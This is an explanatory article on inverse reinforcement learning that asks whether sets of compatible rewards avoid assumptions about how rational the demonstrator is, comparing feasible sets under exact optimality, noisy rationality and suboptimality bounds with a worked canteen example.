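# Do sets of compatible rewards in inverse reinforcement learning avoid assuming how rational the demonstrator is?

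## What a set of compatible rewards is, and why it might seem to need no assumption

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal or a computer program. An IRL algorithm takes a record of the agent's behaviour and returns a reward function, a collection of numbers that represent what the agent wants. Ng and Russell (2000) first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and noted that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

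Most later methods pick one reward function out of that set. Since 2021 a line of theoretical work has returned the whole set instead, and some papers, such as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), call their version "model-free". The word suggests that the set needs no theory of how the demonstrator (the agent whose behaviour the algorithm observes) makes decisions. That would be a considerable advantage with human demonstrators, who make mistakes, often systematic ones, but it is less clear whether the sets have this advantage.

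### Why anyone wants the reward function

Reproducing a demonstrator's behaviour does not require inferring what the demonstrator wants. Imitation learning fits a rule to pairs of situations and actions, without assuming that the actions were good. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares it with the branches of econometrics that summarise behaviour without inferring preferences. Both approaches are poor guides to situations that do not closely resemble past ones, because they only summarise past behaviour.

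Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has seldom varied much, so past data are little help in predicting what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want and computed how people with those preferences would behave under other tax rates. IRL serves the same purpose in machine learning. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a team inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to recommend routes, improving global route quality by 16 to 24%.

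To infer people's wants from their behaviour, both fields assume that people act to maximise expected reward, given their beliefs about what their actions will bring. It is reasonable to ask whether a more cautious kind of answer could do without this rationality assumption.

### The vocabulary of sequential choice

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after each action), a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a delivery driver, the states might be road junctions and the actions the available turns. The transition probabilities would give the chance of reaching each junction after a turn, and the reward function would assign a number to each turn at each junction, high for a quick road and low for a toll road.

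A policy, written π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Anyone who follows a policy collects a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. Because the environment may be random, we compare policies by their expected return, and the resulting ranking of all policies is the policy ordering. An action's value in a state is the expected return from taking that action now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. An optimal policy takes only the highest-value actions in each state.

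Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. In IRL, the observer knows the demonstrator's policy and every part of the MDP except the reward function, and tries to infer the reward function from them. In practice, the observer must estimate the policy from a finite sample of actions. But the difficulties that matter here would remain with unlimited data, so for simplicity we suppose that the observer knows the policy exactly.

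### Why one policy fits many rewards

If the observer believes that the demonstrator behaves optimally, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes. Every policy earns the same return under this reward, so every policy is optimal. This solution is useless, but the data do not rule it out.

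Other sources of ambiguity are less trivial. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change how policies are ranked. Neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state. Along any path, the added terms cancel in pairs. For example, the γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −Φ(s₁) from the second, which is discounted to −γΦ(s₁). Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on the starting state, so shaping can change individual rewards a great deal without changing the ranking of policies.

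Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* that seeing an expert take an action supports the conclusion that the action is optimal, but does not show how much worse the alternatives are. For example, a driver who always avoids a certain road may find it slightly slow or may be terrified of it.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because reward functions that rank all policies the same way work equally well for most purposes, at least in the environment where the observer learned them. The ambiguity does harm when two reward functions agree about the observed situation but disagree about another. For example, someone who walks to work every day may want the exercise or may want to save the bus fare. Either motive makes walking the best choice. If the bus becomes free, the two motives lead to different predictions, and the observer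 can't tell from past walks which one is right.

### Reporting all the rewards instead of one

For two decades, the usual response was to add a rule for choosing one reward function. Ng and Russell suggested picking one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the others. Later authors used maximum margins, maximum entropy and several other criteria. Each gives a definite answer, but that answer depends partly on the criterion as well as on the demonstrator.

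Metelli and colleagues ran into this problem in 2021 when they asked how much small errors in an observer's estimates of the transition probabilities and the expert's policy affect the recovered reward function. Any answer would depend on the selection rule. They therefore treated an IRL algorithm as a choice function that picks one member from the set of reward functions that solve a given problem, and they studied the set itself.

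They proved that every reward function in the true set has one close to it in the estimated set, and they bounded the distance between the two. One part of the bound comes from errors in the transition probabilities, and the other from mistakes about which actions the expert plays. More data shrink both parts, so an observer can estimate the set with a guarantee, whereas even unlimited data from one environment may not identify the expert's own reward function.

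The new viewpoint is appealing because it "circumvents the ambiguity problem, postponing the reward selection" (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023, *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) describes the same work as focusing "solely on the expert's intentions". *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) describes the set as the common theoretical framework for the subject, but also shows that nobody can estimate it efficiently without further assumptions when the number of states is very large.

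A set of compatible rewards postpones the choice of a reward function but does not remove the need to choose. The 2021 paper includes an algorithm that gathers data about the set, but it still uses an ordinary IRL method at the end to choose a reward function from it. The set separates what the evidence supports from what comes from the user's criterion for choosing. But what counts as evidence here already includes an assumption about the demonstrator.

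### The behavioural model inside the definition

A reward function is a list of numbers and a policy is a list of probabilities, so whether they are compatible depends on how we assume an agent's reward function determines its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption a behavioural model. They define it as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the policy that an agent with that reward function would follow.

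The feasible reward set for an observed policy π is then

{ R : f(R) = π },

that is, all the reward functions that f turns into the observed policy. Mathematicians call this the inverse image of π under f. Skalse and Abate describe the same thing from the other end. They use f to sort all possible reward functions into groups, placing two in the same group when f gives the same policy for both. Observing the demonstrator identifies the group and can do no more than that, however long the observation goes on.

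f may allow more than one policy for a reward R. For example, an optimal agent who is indifferent between two actions may take either, or mix them in any proportion. The condition f(R) = π then means that π is among the policies that f allows for R. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write the optimality assumption this way in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*.

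Researchers have used several behavioural models:

- Exact optimality, under which the demonstrator takes only the best actions. This is the model in the original definition of the feasible set, where "feasible" means that the expert's policy is optimal under the reward function.
- Boltzmann rationality, under which the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value). Better actions are more likely, and a larger β means fewer mistakes.
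- Maximum causal entropy, under which the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its behaviour random.
- A suboptimality bound, under which the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible by no more than a stated amount, written ε or ξ. This allows many policies for each reward function.

The set of compatible rewards changes with the assumed model of the expert's behaviour. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) list the sets that follow from one demonstrated policy if the expert is optimal, entropy-maximising or suboptimal by at most a given amount, and each set has a different defining condition. In their paper on reward centroids, they index the symbol for the feasible set by the behavioural model. Much of the literature uses a symbol that mentions only the environment and the policy, which makes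 it easier to forget that the set also depends on f.

f describes more than how often the demonstrator slips. Computing a policy from a reward function also requires a discount factor and transition probabilities, and these should be the ones the demonstrator acts on. A person who cares little about next year, or who has a false belief about where a road leads, may behave quite differently from a patient, well-informed person with the same wants. Skalse and Abate therefore make the discount factor and transition probabilities parameters of the behavioural model.

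### Uncertainty about the reward and uncertainty about the model

An observer who knows the policy perfectly may therefore still not know which behavioural model is correct, and hence which feasible set to consider. Even given a model, the observer may not know which reward function in the feasible set is the demonstrator's own.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats both the behavioural model and the reward, R, as unknown. It calls the behavioural model a planner, p, and counts a pair (p, R) as compatible with the observed policy, π, when p(R) = π. The observer sees only π. A feasible reward set contains every R that is compatible with π for a fixed p.

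New evidence also affects uncertainty about the reward differently from uncertainty about the planner. If the demonstrator is optimal, watching the same person in many different environments can narrow down the reward function, because rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this may not reduce uncertainty about the planner, since an agent of unknown rationality may have the same peculiarities in every environment. It is also hard to determine the planner by other means. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Yet inferring the reward depends on such an account, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also treats modelling the human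 correctly as instrumental to identifying the reward function correctly.

### What the two sides hold

There is a reasonable case that returning a set of rewards avoids the contestable choices. Older probabilistic methods made two commitments at once. Maximum entropy IRL, for instance, assumes a particular pattern of noise in the demonstrator's choices and returns the single reward function that best fits the data under that pattern. A researcher who returns a set drops the single answer and may drop the noise pattern too. If the set rests on a suboptimality bound, the researcher assumes a limit on how much reward the demonstrator loses through mistakes, but not which mistakes they are. This is a much weaker assumption than a probability for every action, and Kim and colleagues have this kind of construction in mind when they describe a method as model-free. On this view, whatever is still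 in dispute stays inside the set and can be resolved later with better information.

The opposing view is that the set defers only the choice of R. Someone must still fix f, or at least a bound that serves the same purpose, before there is a set to report. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that judging how likely a policy is under a given reward function requires summing over the planners that might connect them, weighting each by its probability. Without those weights, the sum is undefined. Several authors who work on feasible sets accept at least this much. In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli treat an IRL problem as incompletely formulated until a model of behaviour is specified.

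Much of the disagreement is about how weak an assumption can be before it stops counting as one, and whether anything useful remains at that point. This matters in practice because people may rely on the set to make decisions. Lazzati and Metelli, in the paper on robustness, recommend the decision whose worst result over the whole feasible set is least bad. They can guarantee that the actual loss is no greater than in that worst case because the set contains the true reward function. If the behavioural model is wrong, the true reward function may lie outside the set, and the actual loss could then be greater.

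Economists face a closely related problem when they try to judge what is good for people who do not always choose well. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, among others, have tried to place bounds on a person's welfare using choices alone, without first settling on a theory of how the person decides.

### Three options, chosen 60, 30 and 10% of the time

A small example is enough to test both views. A demonstrator repeatedly faces the same choice between three options, A, B and C, such as three dishes on a canteen menu that never changes. Over many identical occasions, the demonstrator picks A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%.

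This is an MDP with one state and three actions, and each occasion ends once the demonstrator has chosen. There are no later rewards, so the discount factor has no effect and the value of an option is its reward. A reward function is three numbers, R(A), R(B) and R(C). The demonstrator's policy is π = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the observer knows it exactly.

Several accounts could explain this person's choices. A may be the favourite, and the other choices slips of attention. The person may have no preference among the dishes and take A most often out of habit. Or the person may be happiest with C but usually give in to A, which is nearest the till. Each account combines a reward function with a behavioural model, and each produces the same 60, 30 and 10%.

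## The set under exact optimality and under noisy rationality

The canteen example has no feasible reward set until someone supplies a behavioural model, and exact optimality is the oldest choice.

### Rewards that make the demonstrator optimal

Suppose the demonstrator behaves optimally. Let V(s) be the expected return from following the policy π from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a once in state s and following π after that. The action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is what the demonstrator would gain by switching to that action for one step.

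If some action had a positive advantage, switching to it would raise the return, so π would not be optimal. If no action has a positive advantage, no change of policy helps. Now, V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the demonstrator's own choices, so the advantages of those choices average out at zero. Numbers that average zero and are never positive must all be zero. A reward function therefore belongs to the feasible set exactly when it meets two conditions:

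- every action that the demonstrator sometimes takes has an advantage of zero;
- every action that the demonstrator never takes has an advantage of zero or less.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives an early version for rewards that depend only on the state. An action then matters only through where it leads, so the observed action must lead to next states that are on average at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows in a set of lecture slides, this follows directly from the definition of an optimal policy. If P₁ and Pₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for the observed action and an alternative, the condition is P₁V ≥ PₐV. Substituting V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, turns it into a list of linear inequalities in the unknown reward:

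(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) proves the two conditions on advantages for tasks with a fixed number of steps. If the demonstrator takes only one action in each state and every other action has a strictly negative advantage, the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one.

These conditions let an observer test any reward function that someone proposes. They do not say how to write down all the reward functions that would pass. Metelli and colleagues supplied such a formula in 2021, and it takes two steps to derive. Let ζ(s, a) ≥ 0 be the amount by which an untaken action falls short, so that Q(s, a) = V(s) − ζ(s, a) for untaken actions and Q(s, a) = V(s) for the rest. By definition, Q(s, a) is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the next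 state and E is the average over the possible next states. Setting the two expressions equal gives

r(s, a) = −ζ(s, a)·1[π(a|s) = 0] + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

where 1[π(a|s) = 0] equals one for actions that the demonstrator never takes in state s, and zero for the others.

The first term comes from optimality and is a penalty on untaken actions, which the observer may set to any size from zero upwards. The other two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −V. They would be there whatever we assumed about the demonstrator's skill, as long as the demonstrator cares about discounted return.

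Conversely, any ζ ≥ 0 and any function V give a reward in the set. The shaping term does not affect how policies rank, so we can ignore it. The remaining reward is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and zero or negative for all others. The demonstrator therefore earns zero and no policy can earn more, so the demonstrator's policy is optimal.

This result is very permissive when the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state. With 100 states and five actions, a reward function consists of 500 numbers, and the observer may choose 400 penalties and 100 values of V, which is also 500 numbers. The only constraint from the data is that the penalties cannot be negative. Poiani and colleagues narrow the range of possible penalties by adding less skilled experts with known limits on their shortfall.

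### What happens when the demonstrator takes every action

The formula depends on the policy only through which actions have probability zero. An action the demonstrator takes 60% of the time is treated the same as one taken once in a million times. Lazzati and colleagues point out that learning the set efficiently therefore requires knowing exactly which actions the demonstrator ever takes in each state.

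In the canteen, the demonstrator takes all three options, so there are no untaken actions to penalise. Nothing follows the choice, so the term γE[V(s′)] is zero too. The formula reduces to r(a) = V for every option, which means

R(A) = R(B) = R(C).

Under exact optimality, someone who picks dish A 60% of the time and dish C 10% of the time must value the dishes equally.

The same thing happens in larger problems. If the demonstrator takes every action in every state with some probability, however small, the set contains only shaping rewards, which make all policies equally good. Under this model, a driver who very occasionally takes each wrong turn would have no preference about where to go.

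Lazzati and colleagues note that all rewards outside the set count as equally wrong. For example, the canteen set excludes a reward function that puts A a millionth of a point above B, just as it excludes one that puts A a million points above B. They consider the set "a mere theoretical tool", partly because it contains infinitely many reward functions, so no algorithm can print them all.

### Why more data cannot correct the assumption

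With enough data, an observer can estimate the feasible set with guaranteed accuracy. This ensures that the true reward function is in the estimated set, or close to it, only if the demonstrator is optimal.

Lindner and colleagues judge an estimated set by comparing it with the exact set, which contains all the rewards that make the expert's actual policy optimal in the actual environment. Every reward in the exact set must have a counterpart in the estimated set that leads to nearly as good behaviour, which they compare to "recall" in information retrieval. Every reward in the estimated set must also have such a counterpart in the exact set. This second requirement, which they compare to "precision", stops the estimate from being needlessly large.

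The errors again come from the observer's estimates of the expert's policy and of the environment. In one illustration, a person prefers a treasure to a carrot but recommends the path to the carrot because the treasure is very hard to reach. Someone who saw only the recommendation might conclude that the person likes carrots. Their algorithm explores the environment to reduce both kinds of error, and they prove how many samples suffice.

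Metelli and colleagues proved in 2023 that no method can do the job with fewer than a certain number of samples. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps, the number grows in proportion to

(H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S)

where ε is the error the observer will tolerate and δ is the probability of exceeding it. Halving the tolerated error takes four times as many samples. They also showed that simply sampling every state and action equally often comes close to this minimum.

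*Offline Inverse RL* (2024) studies an observer who has a fixed record and cannot ask the expert about situations missing from the record. If the record misses at least one state at every stage of the task, the rewards that the observer can be sure belong to the feasible set are all "almost-constant", and extra copies of the same records do not fix this.

In all of these results, the target is the exact set, whose definition assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. Suppose that the person in the canteen likes A best and chooses B or C only by mistake. On the first day, the person takes A, and the estimated set contains every reward function with R(A) at least as high as R(B) and R(C), including the true one. When the person first takes B, the set shrinks to reward functions with R(A) = R(B) ≥ R(C) and no longer includes the true one. Once the person has also taken C, the set contains only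 reward functions that give all three options the same reward.

After 50 lunches, there is about a 99.5% chance that the observer has seen the person take C at least once. Once that happens, the estimated set equals the exact set, and no further lunch can change it. The estimate then has no statistical error, but it has excluded the person's true reward.

### Rewards that explain a noisy demonstrator

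The obvious remedy is a model that expects mistakes, such as Boltzmann rationality. The value in its formula, exp(β × value), supposes the best possible behaviour afterwards. Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking logarithms gives

value(a) − value(b) = (1/β) ln[π(a|s)/π(b|s)].

Under noisy rationality with a known β, the observer can use how often the demonstrator chooses each action to infer how much better one action is than another, which could not be determined under exact optimality.

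This settles the penalties. Let m(s) be the probability of the demonstrator's most frequent action in state s, which is also the best action under this model. Any other action falls short of it by (1/β) ln[m(s)/π(a|s)]. The same two steps as before then give

r(s, a) = (1/β) ln[π(a|s)/m(s)] + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The shaping terms are the same as under exact optimality, and V is still free. But the observer can no longer choose the penalties.

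In the other noisy model, maximum causal entropy, the bonus for random behaviour is a weight α times the entropy of the choice probabilities. Entropy is a standard measure of randomness. It is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. The resulting probabilities have the same exponential form, except that the value of an action now includes the bonuses the person expects to collect later. In this model α ln π(a|s) equals the action's value minus the value of the state, so

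r(s, a) = α ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

In the canteen, the two noisy models give the same set if α = 1/β, because there is no later choice to anticipate. They can differ when one choice follows another. A Boltzmann-rational person evaluates each action as though all later choices will be perfect, but then makes mistakes in those too. An entropy-maximising person takes the later randomness into account, and may even choose a worse action more often than a better one. Skalse and Abate give the example of choosing between a direct train and a route that is slightly faster, but only if the traveller catches every connection. They suggest that a person with limited planning ability may well prefer the direct train, and that the entropy bonus roughly captures this kind of caution.

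The table compares the sets for an environment with 100 states and five actions. The middle column shows what is left of the reward after we remove the shaping.

| Assumption about the demonstrator | Reward without shaping | Numbers left free, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, and takes one action per state | 0 for taken actions, any number ≤ 0 for the others | 500 |
| Optimal, and takes every action sometimes | 0 everywhere | 100 |
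| Boltzmann-rational, known β | (1/β) ln[π(a\|s)/m(s)] | 100 |
| Maximises causal entropy, known α | α ln π(a\|s) | 100 |

A more specific model of the demonstrator generally allows fewer reward functions. An observer who assumed only that the person takes better dishes more often would conclude that R(A) > R(B) > R(C), with gaps of any size. Assuming Boltzmann rationality with a particular β also fixes the gaps, which gives a smaller set inside the first. Sets with the same number of free parameters can still contain entirely different reward functions, as in the last three rows of the table.

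### How much ambiguity is left

If rewards may depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, they can also differ by what Skalse and Abate call redistribution, which changes the rewards for individual next states but not the expected reward for taking an action in a given state. Suppose a bus is late half the time. One person gets 10 points from a punctual bus and nothing from a late one, while another gets 5 points from either. Both expect 5 points from taking the bus, and both behave the same way. The reward for a next state that never occurs can be anything. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions give the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and redistribution, and that the same is true of the maximum causal entropy model.

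Neither kind of ambiguity matters much in the environment where the observer learned the reward function, because all the rewards in either noisy set rank the policies in the same order. The rewards in the set under exact optimality share the same best policies but can rank the other policies differently, except in some special cases, such as a single choice between two actions.

According to Skalse and Abate, the favourable result holds only if the data come from a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising policy, a condition they describe as unrealistic. They also prove that the remaining ambiguity can become harmful when someone uses the reward function in a different environment. For example, if a new timetable makes the bus always punctual, the two passengers no longer expect the same reward from taking it.

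In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch characterised all the rewards that lead to a given policy under an entropy bonus. They also showed that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by seeing policies for the same reward under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a method for choosing which environments to observe. It assumes that the expert follows the entropy-regularised optimal policy in every environment the observer might choose, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The extra environments help to separate reward from shaping, but the observer now needs the behavioural model to hold in each of them.

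### Two sets with nothing in common

For the canteen, Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 gives

R(A) − R(B) = ln(0.6/0.3) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

R(B) − R(C) = ln(0.3/0.1) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

Only the overall level is free, because adding the same constant to all three rewards doesn't change the demonstrator's choices. Under noisy rationality, the set therefore consists of every triple (v, v − ln 2, v − ln 6), where v = R(A) can be any real number. Under exact optimality, it consists of every triple (v, v, v). If we plot the three rewards as coordinates, the two sets are parallel lines with no point in common.

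So the same policy, known exactly, produces two sets of "all compatible rewards" with no reward in common, and at most one of them can contain the person's true reward function. A larger β brings the second line closer to the first, but they do not meet at any finite β.

The difference would matter if the cook wanted to drop a dish. The first set implies that this person will not mind which one goes, while the second implies that A is the worst one to drop. Taking the most cautious decision over either set would not help, because all the rewards in a set have the same implication for this choice.

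Both sets may also exclude the true reward function. For the person who is happiest with C but gives in to A, R(C) is the highest reward, and the reward function lies on neither line. For the person who likes A best and sometimes slips, it lies on the second line only if the slips happen at exactly the rates that the exponential formula predicts for the true gaps. We cannot detect these errors from the data, because both models are fully consistent with the 60, 30 and 10%.

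### The same model in economics

Economists have used the noisy model for decades but interpret it differently. In dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of choices, the person makes no mistakes. Each option has a reward, which the economist wants to estimate, plus a shock that only the person sees and that changes from one occasion to the next. The person takes the option with the highest total, but the choices look random to the economist because the shocks are hidden.

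Deriving choice probabilities from this story requires a distribution for the shocks. If they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many random values, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. Rawat and Rust trace this multinomial logit formula from Daniel McFadden's work on single choices in 1973 to Rust's extension to sequences of choices in 1987. The same formula describes an agent who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus.

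Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models are equivalent when the shocks and the bonus have matching scales. A given reward function then leads to the same values, the same policy and the same probability for every observable sequence of states and actions in both models, so the feasible sets are also the same. In 2002, the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that choices determine the rewards only up to what machine learning calls shaping. Kang adds that this is so "regardless of how rich the data is".

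The two interpretations differ on how rational the person is. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. In the economic interpretation, people don't care about it, and the entropy term is the average benefit they get from responding to shocks the economist cannot see. Rawat and Rust also mention a third interpretation, from Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which entropy represents the effort of learning about the options.

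Which explanation is true matters in practice, even though the reward set is the same. If R(C) = 0 in the canteen, then R(B) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and R(A) = ln 6 ≈ 1.79. Suppose the cook considers serving this person A every day.

- If the choices of B and C are slips, the person currently gets 0.6 × 1.79 + 0.3 × 1.10 ≈ 1.40 points per lunch on average. Serving A every day would raise this to 1.79.
- If they reflect real changes in appetite, as in the economic model, the person currently gets ln 10 ≈ 2.30 points on average, because B and C come up on the days when they are especially welcome. Serving A every day would lower this to 1.79.

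The observer would have the same data and the same reward set in both cases, but the right decision would differ. Choosing the exponential formula is therefore not quite enough to determine what the person's behaviour implies about their interests. The observer must also specify whether the randomness is error.

Economists who need a single reward function usually pick one from the set by fixing the reward of one action, the anchor action, in every state. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor was replacing the engine. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it far from innocuous. The two views are compatible because fixing the anchor's reward at the wrong value never worsens the model's fit to observed behaviour, but can make its predictions about a changed environment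 wrong.

### A reward function that always fits

One member of the maximum causal entropy set is very easy to compute. With α = 1, it is simply the logarithm of the policy:

r(s, a) = ln π(a|s).

To check that the reward function ln π(a|s) fits the observed behaviour, suppose that someone has it and expects every future state to have a value of zero. Under the model, this person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(ln π(a|s)), which is π(a|s), so the predicted behaviour matches the observed behaviour. The person is also right about future values, because a state's value is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities, and they sum to one. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that this reward function always belongs to the set. Rawat and Rust call it the trivial estimator.

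The check assumed only that the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability. It works equally well for a person who maximises reward with an entropy bonus, for one who follows a habit and for one who draws lots. In the canteen the estimator gives R(A) ≈ −0.51, R(B) ≈ −1.20 and R(C) ≈ −2.30, even if C is the person's favourite.

A perfect fit is therefore no evidence for the model. The same is true of Boltzmann rationality because, as Skalse and Abate note, every policy that takes all actions with positive probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward function. A misfit is possible only under further restrictions, for instance if the reward function must be a weighted sum of a few known features or must stay the same across several environments. Even then, it would be unclear whether the behavioural model or the added restriction was wrong.

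The log-policy reward can also mislead when the model is true. Under the model, ln π(a|s) equals the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, minus the value of the current state, so it mixes what people enjoy with what they expect to gain later. For example, people queue at a bus stop because the bus will take them home. The log-policy reward makes queueing rewarding in itself, so anyone using it would predict that people would keep queueing even if the bus stopped running.

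Van der Laan and colleagues show that this reward function correctly gives the difference in value between any two policies, provided that the model holds and that the discount factor and transition probabilities stay the same. The shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so it cancels when we subtract, and we do not need to find the true reward function first. Van der Laan and colleagues also construct estimates of these differences with valid confidence intervals, without requiring the reward function to have any particular mathematical form.

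The intervals account for the limited sample size, but they depend on the model of choice being correct. In the canteen, the estimated benefit of always eating A instead of always eating C is ln 0.6 − ln 0.1 ≈ 1.79. After 10,000 lunches, a standard 95% confidence interval would be roughly 1.72 to 1.86. For the person who prefers C and gives in to A, the true benefit is negative, and more data would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

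## Sets built from a declared limit on the demonstrator's mistakes

A suboptimality bound limits the total reward the demonstrator loses through mistakes but does not restrict the pattern of those mistakes. If a person in the canteen loses at most 0.3 points per lunch, the observer does not have to know whether they are absent-minded, stuck in a habit or in a hurry.

Let J(r, π) be the expected return of policy π under reward function r, and let J*(r) be the highest expected return that any policy can earn. We can call the difference, J*(r) − J(r, π), the demonstrator's loss. With a declared limit ε, the feasible reward set is

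{ r : J*(r) − J(r, π) ≤ ε }

and ε = 0 gives back exact optimality. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers moved from sets that need an optimal demonstrator to sets that rest on such limits alone.

### Weaker experts alongside an optimal one

*Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) keeps one optimal expert and adds less skilled ones. In its example, a racing company can record its professional drivers, test drivers and trainees. All the drivers have the same goal, and the company knows a limit ξ on how much worse each weaker driver performs than the professional.

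The professional's driving does not show how bad the avoided actions are, but a trainee takes some of them. If the trainee still loses little overall, those actions can't be very bad.

The optimal-expert set has a penalty ζ(s, a) for each action that the optimal expert never takes, and the weaker expert adds a constraint on these penalties. Let d(s | s′) be the expected discounted number of visits that the weaker expert makes to state s after starting from state s′, and let πᵢ(a|s) be the probability that the weaker expert takes action a there. Then for every starting state s′,

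Σₛ d(s | s′) Σₐ πᵢ(a|s) ζ(s, a) ≤ ξ

where the inner sum covers only actions that the optimal expert never takes. Each such action costs the weaker expert ζ(s, a). The left-hand side adds up these costs, discounting later ones, so it equals the return that the weaker expert loses when starting from s′. The constraint is linear in the penalties, which makes it easy to check.

Poiani and colleagues illustrate this with two states. In state S₀, the optimal expert takes action A₁ and the weaker one takes A₂. Both actions lead to S₁, where the two experts behave identically. The optimal expert's choice implies r(S₀, A₁) ≥ r(S₀, A₂), and the declared limit adds

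r(S₀, A₁) − r(S₀, A₂) ≤ ξ.

If both rewards must lie between 0 and 1, a limit of ξ = 0.5 removes a quarter of the combinations that the optimal expert alone would allow.

A weaker expert who behaves exactly like the optimal one adds no constraint on the reward, because there are no avoided actions to sum over. A large enough limit ξ adds none either. With rewards between 0 and 1, every return lies between 0 and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so every policy satisfies any limit of 1/(1 − γ) or more. For γ = 0.9, that threshold is 10. The constraint is also loose for actions that the weaker expert seldom takes. If the expert takes an avoided action only 10% of the time, that action's penalty may be as large as 10ξ. Poiani and colleagues prove that such rare actions also raise the number of samples needed to estimate the set.

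The method still assumes that one expert is optimal, and data from other experts can only remove rewards from the set compatible with that expert. If that expert makes mistakes, the other data cannot restore a reward that the assumption has excluded. In the canteen, treating the demonstrator as the optimal expert forces R(A) = R(B) = R(C), whatever the colleagues choose for lunch.

### Where a limit could come from

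The demonstrator's loss depends on the reward function, which the observer does not know. Poiani and colleagues point out that ξ may be a crude overestimate, and they derive values that hold for every reward function with entries between 0 and 1:

- If the weaker expert has the same reward function but plans with the wrong transition probabilities, ξ = 2γD/(1 − γ)², where D is the largest total difference between the true probabilities and the assumed ones after any action.
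- If the weaker expert has the same reward function but a different discount factor, γ′, then ξ = 2|γ − γ′|/((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).
- If the weaker expert's action probabilities differ from the optimal expert's by a total of at most η in every state, ξ = η/(1 − γ).

These limits are safe but can be very loose. If γ = 0.9 and the weaker expert is slightly less patient, with γ′ = 0.8, the formula gives ξ = 10, which is too large to exclude any reward. For false beliefs, ξ reaches 10 once the expert moves about three percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

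The first two limits also start from an account of how the expert decides. Perfect planning with a particular wrong discount factor is a complete model of the expert's behaviour, and ξ only summarises its consequences. The third limit comes from comparing the expert's actions with those of someone we already assume is optimal. In each case the observer gets the limit by assuming something else about the experts.

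Measuring the loss directly would be more convincing, but it requires some knowledge of the reward. In one experiment, Poiani and colleagues took a forest-management problem with ten states and two actions and ran a standard algorithm that improves a policy step by step. They treated the intermediate policies as weaker experts and calculated each ξ from the true reward function. These limits greatly reduced the possible penalties for many actions. This shows how much good limits can help, but an observer who had the true reward function would not need to infer it. A racing company could use lap times instead, because it already knows that its drivers want to go fast. Lap times would be a poorer guide to the losses of drivers who also care about safety or tyre wear.

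### A range of mistakes and a graded score

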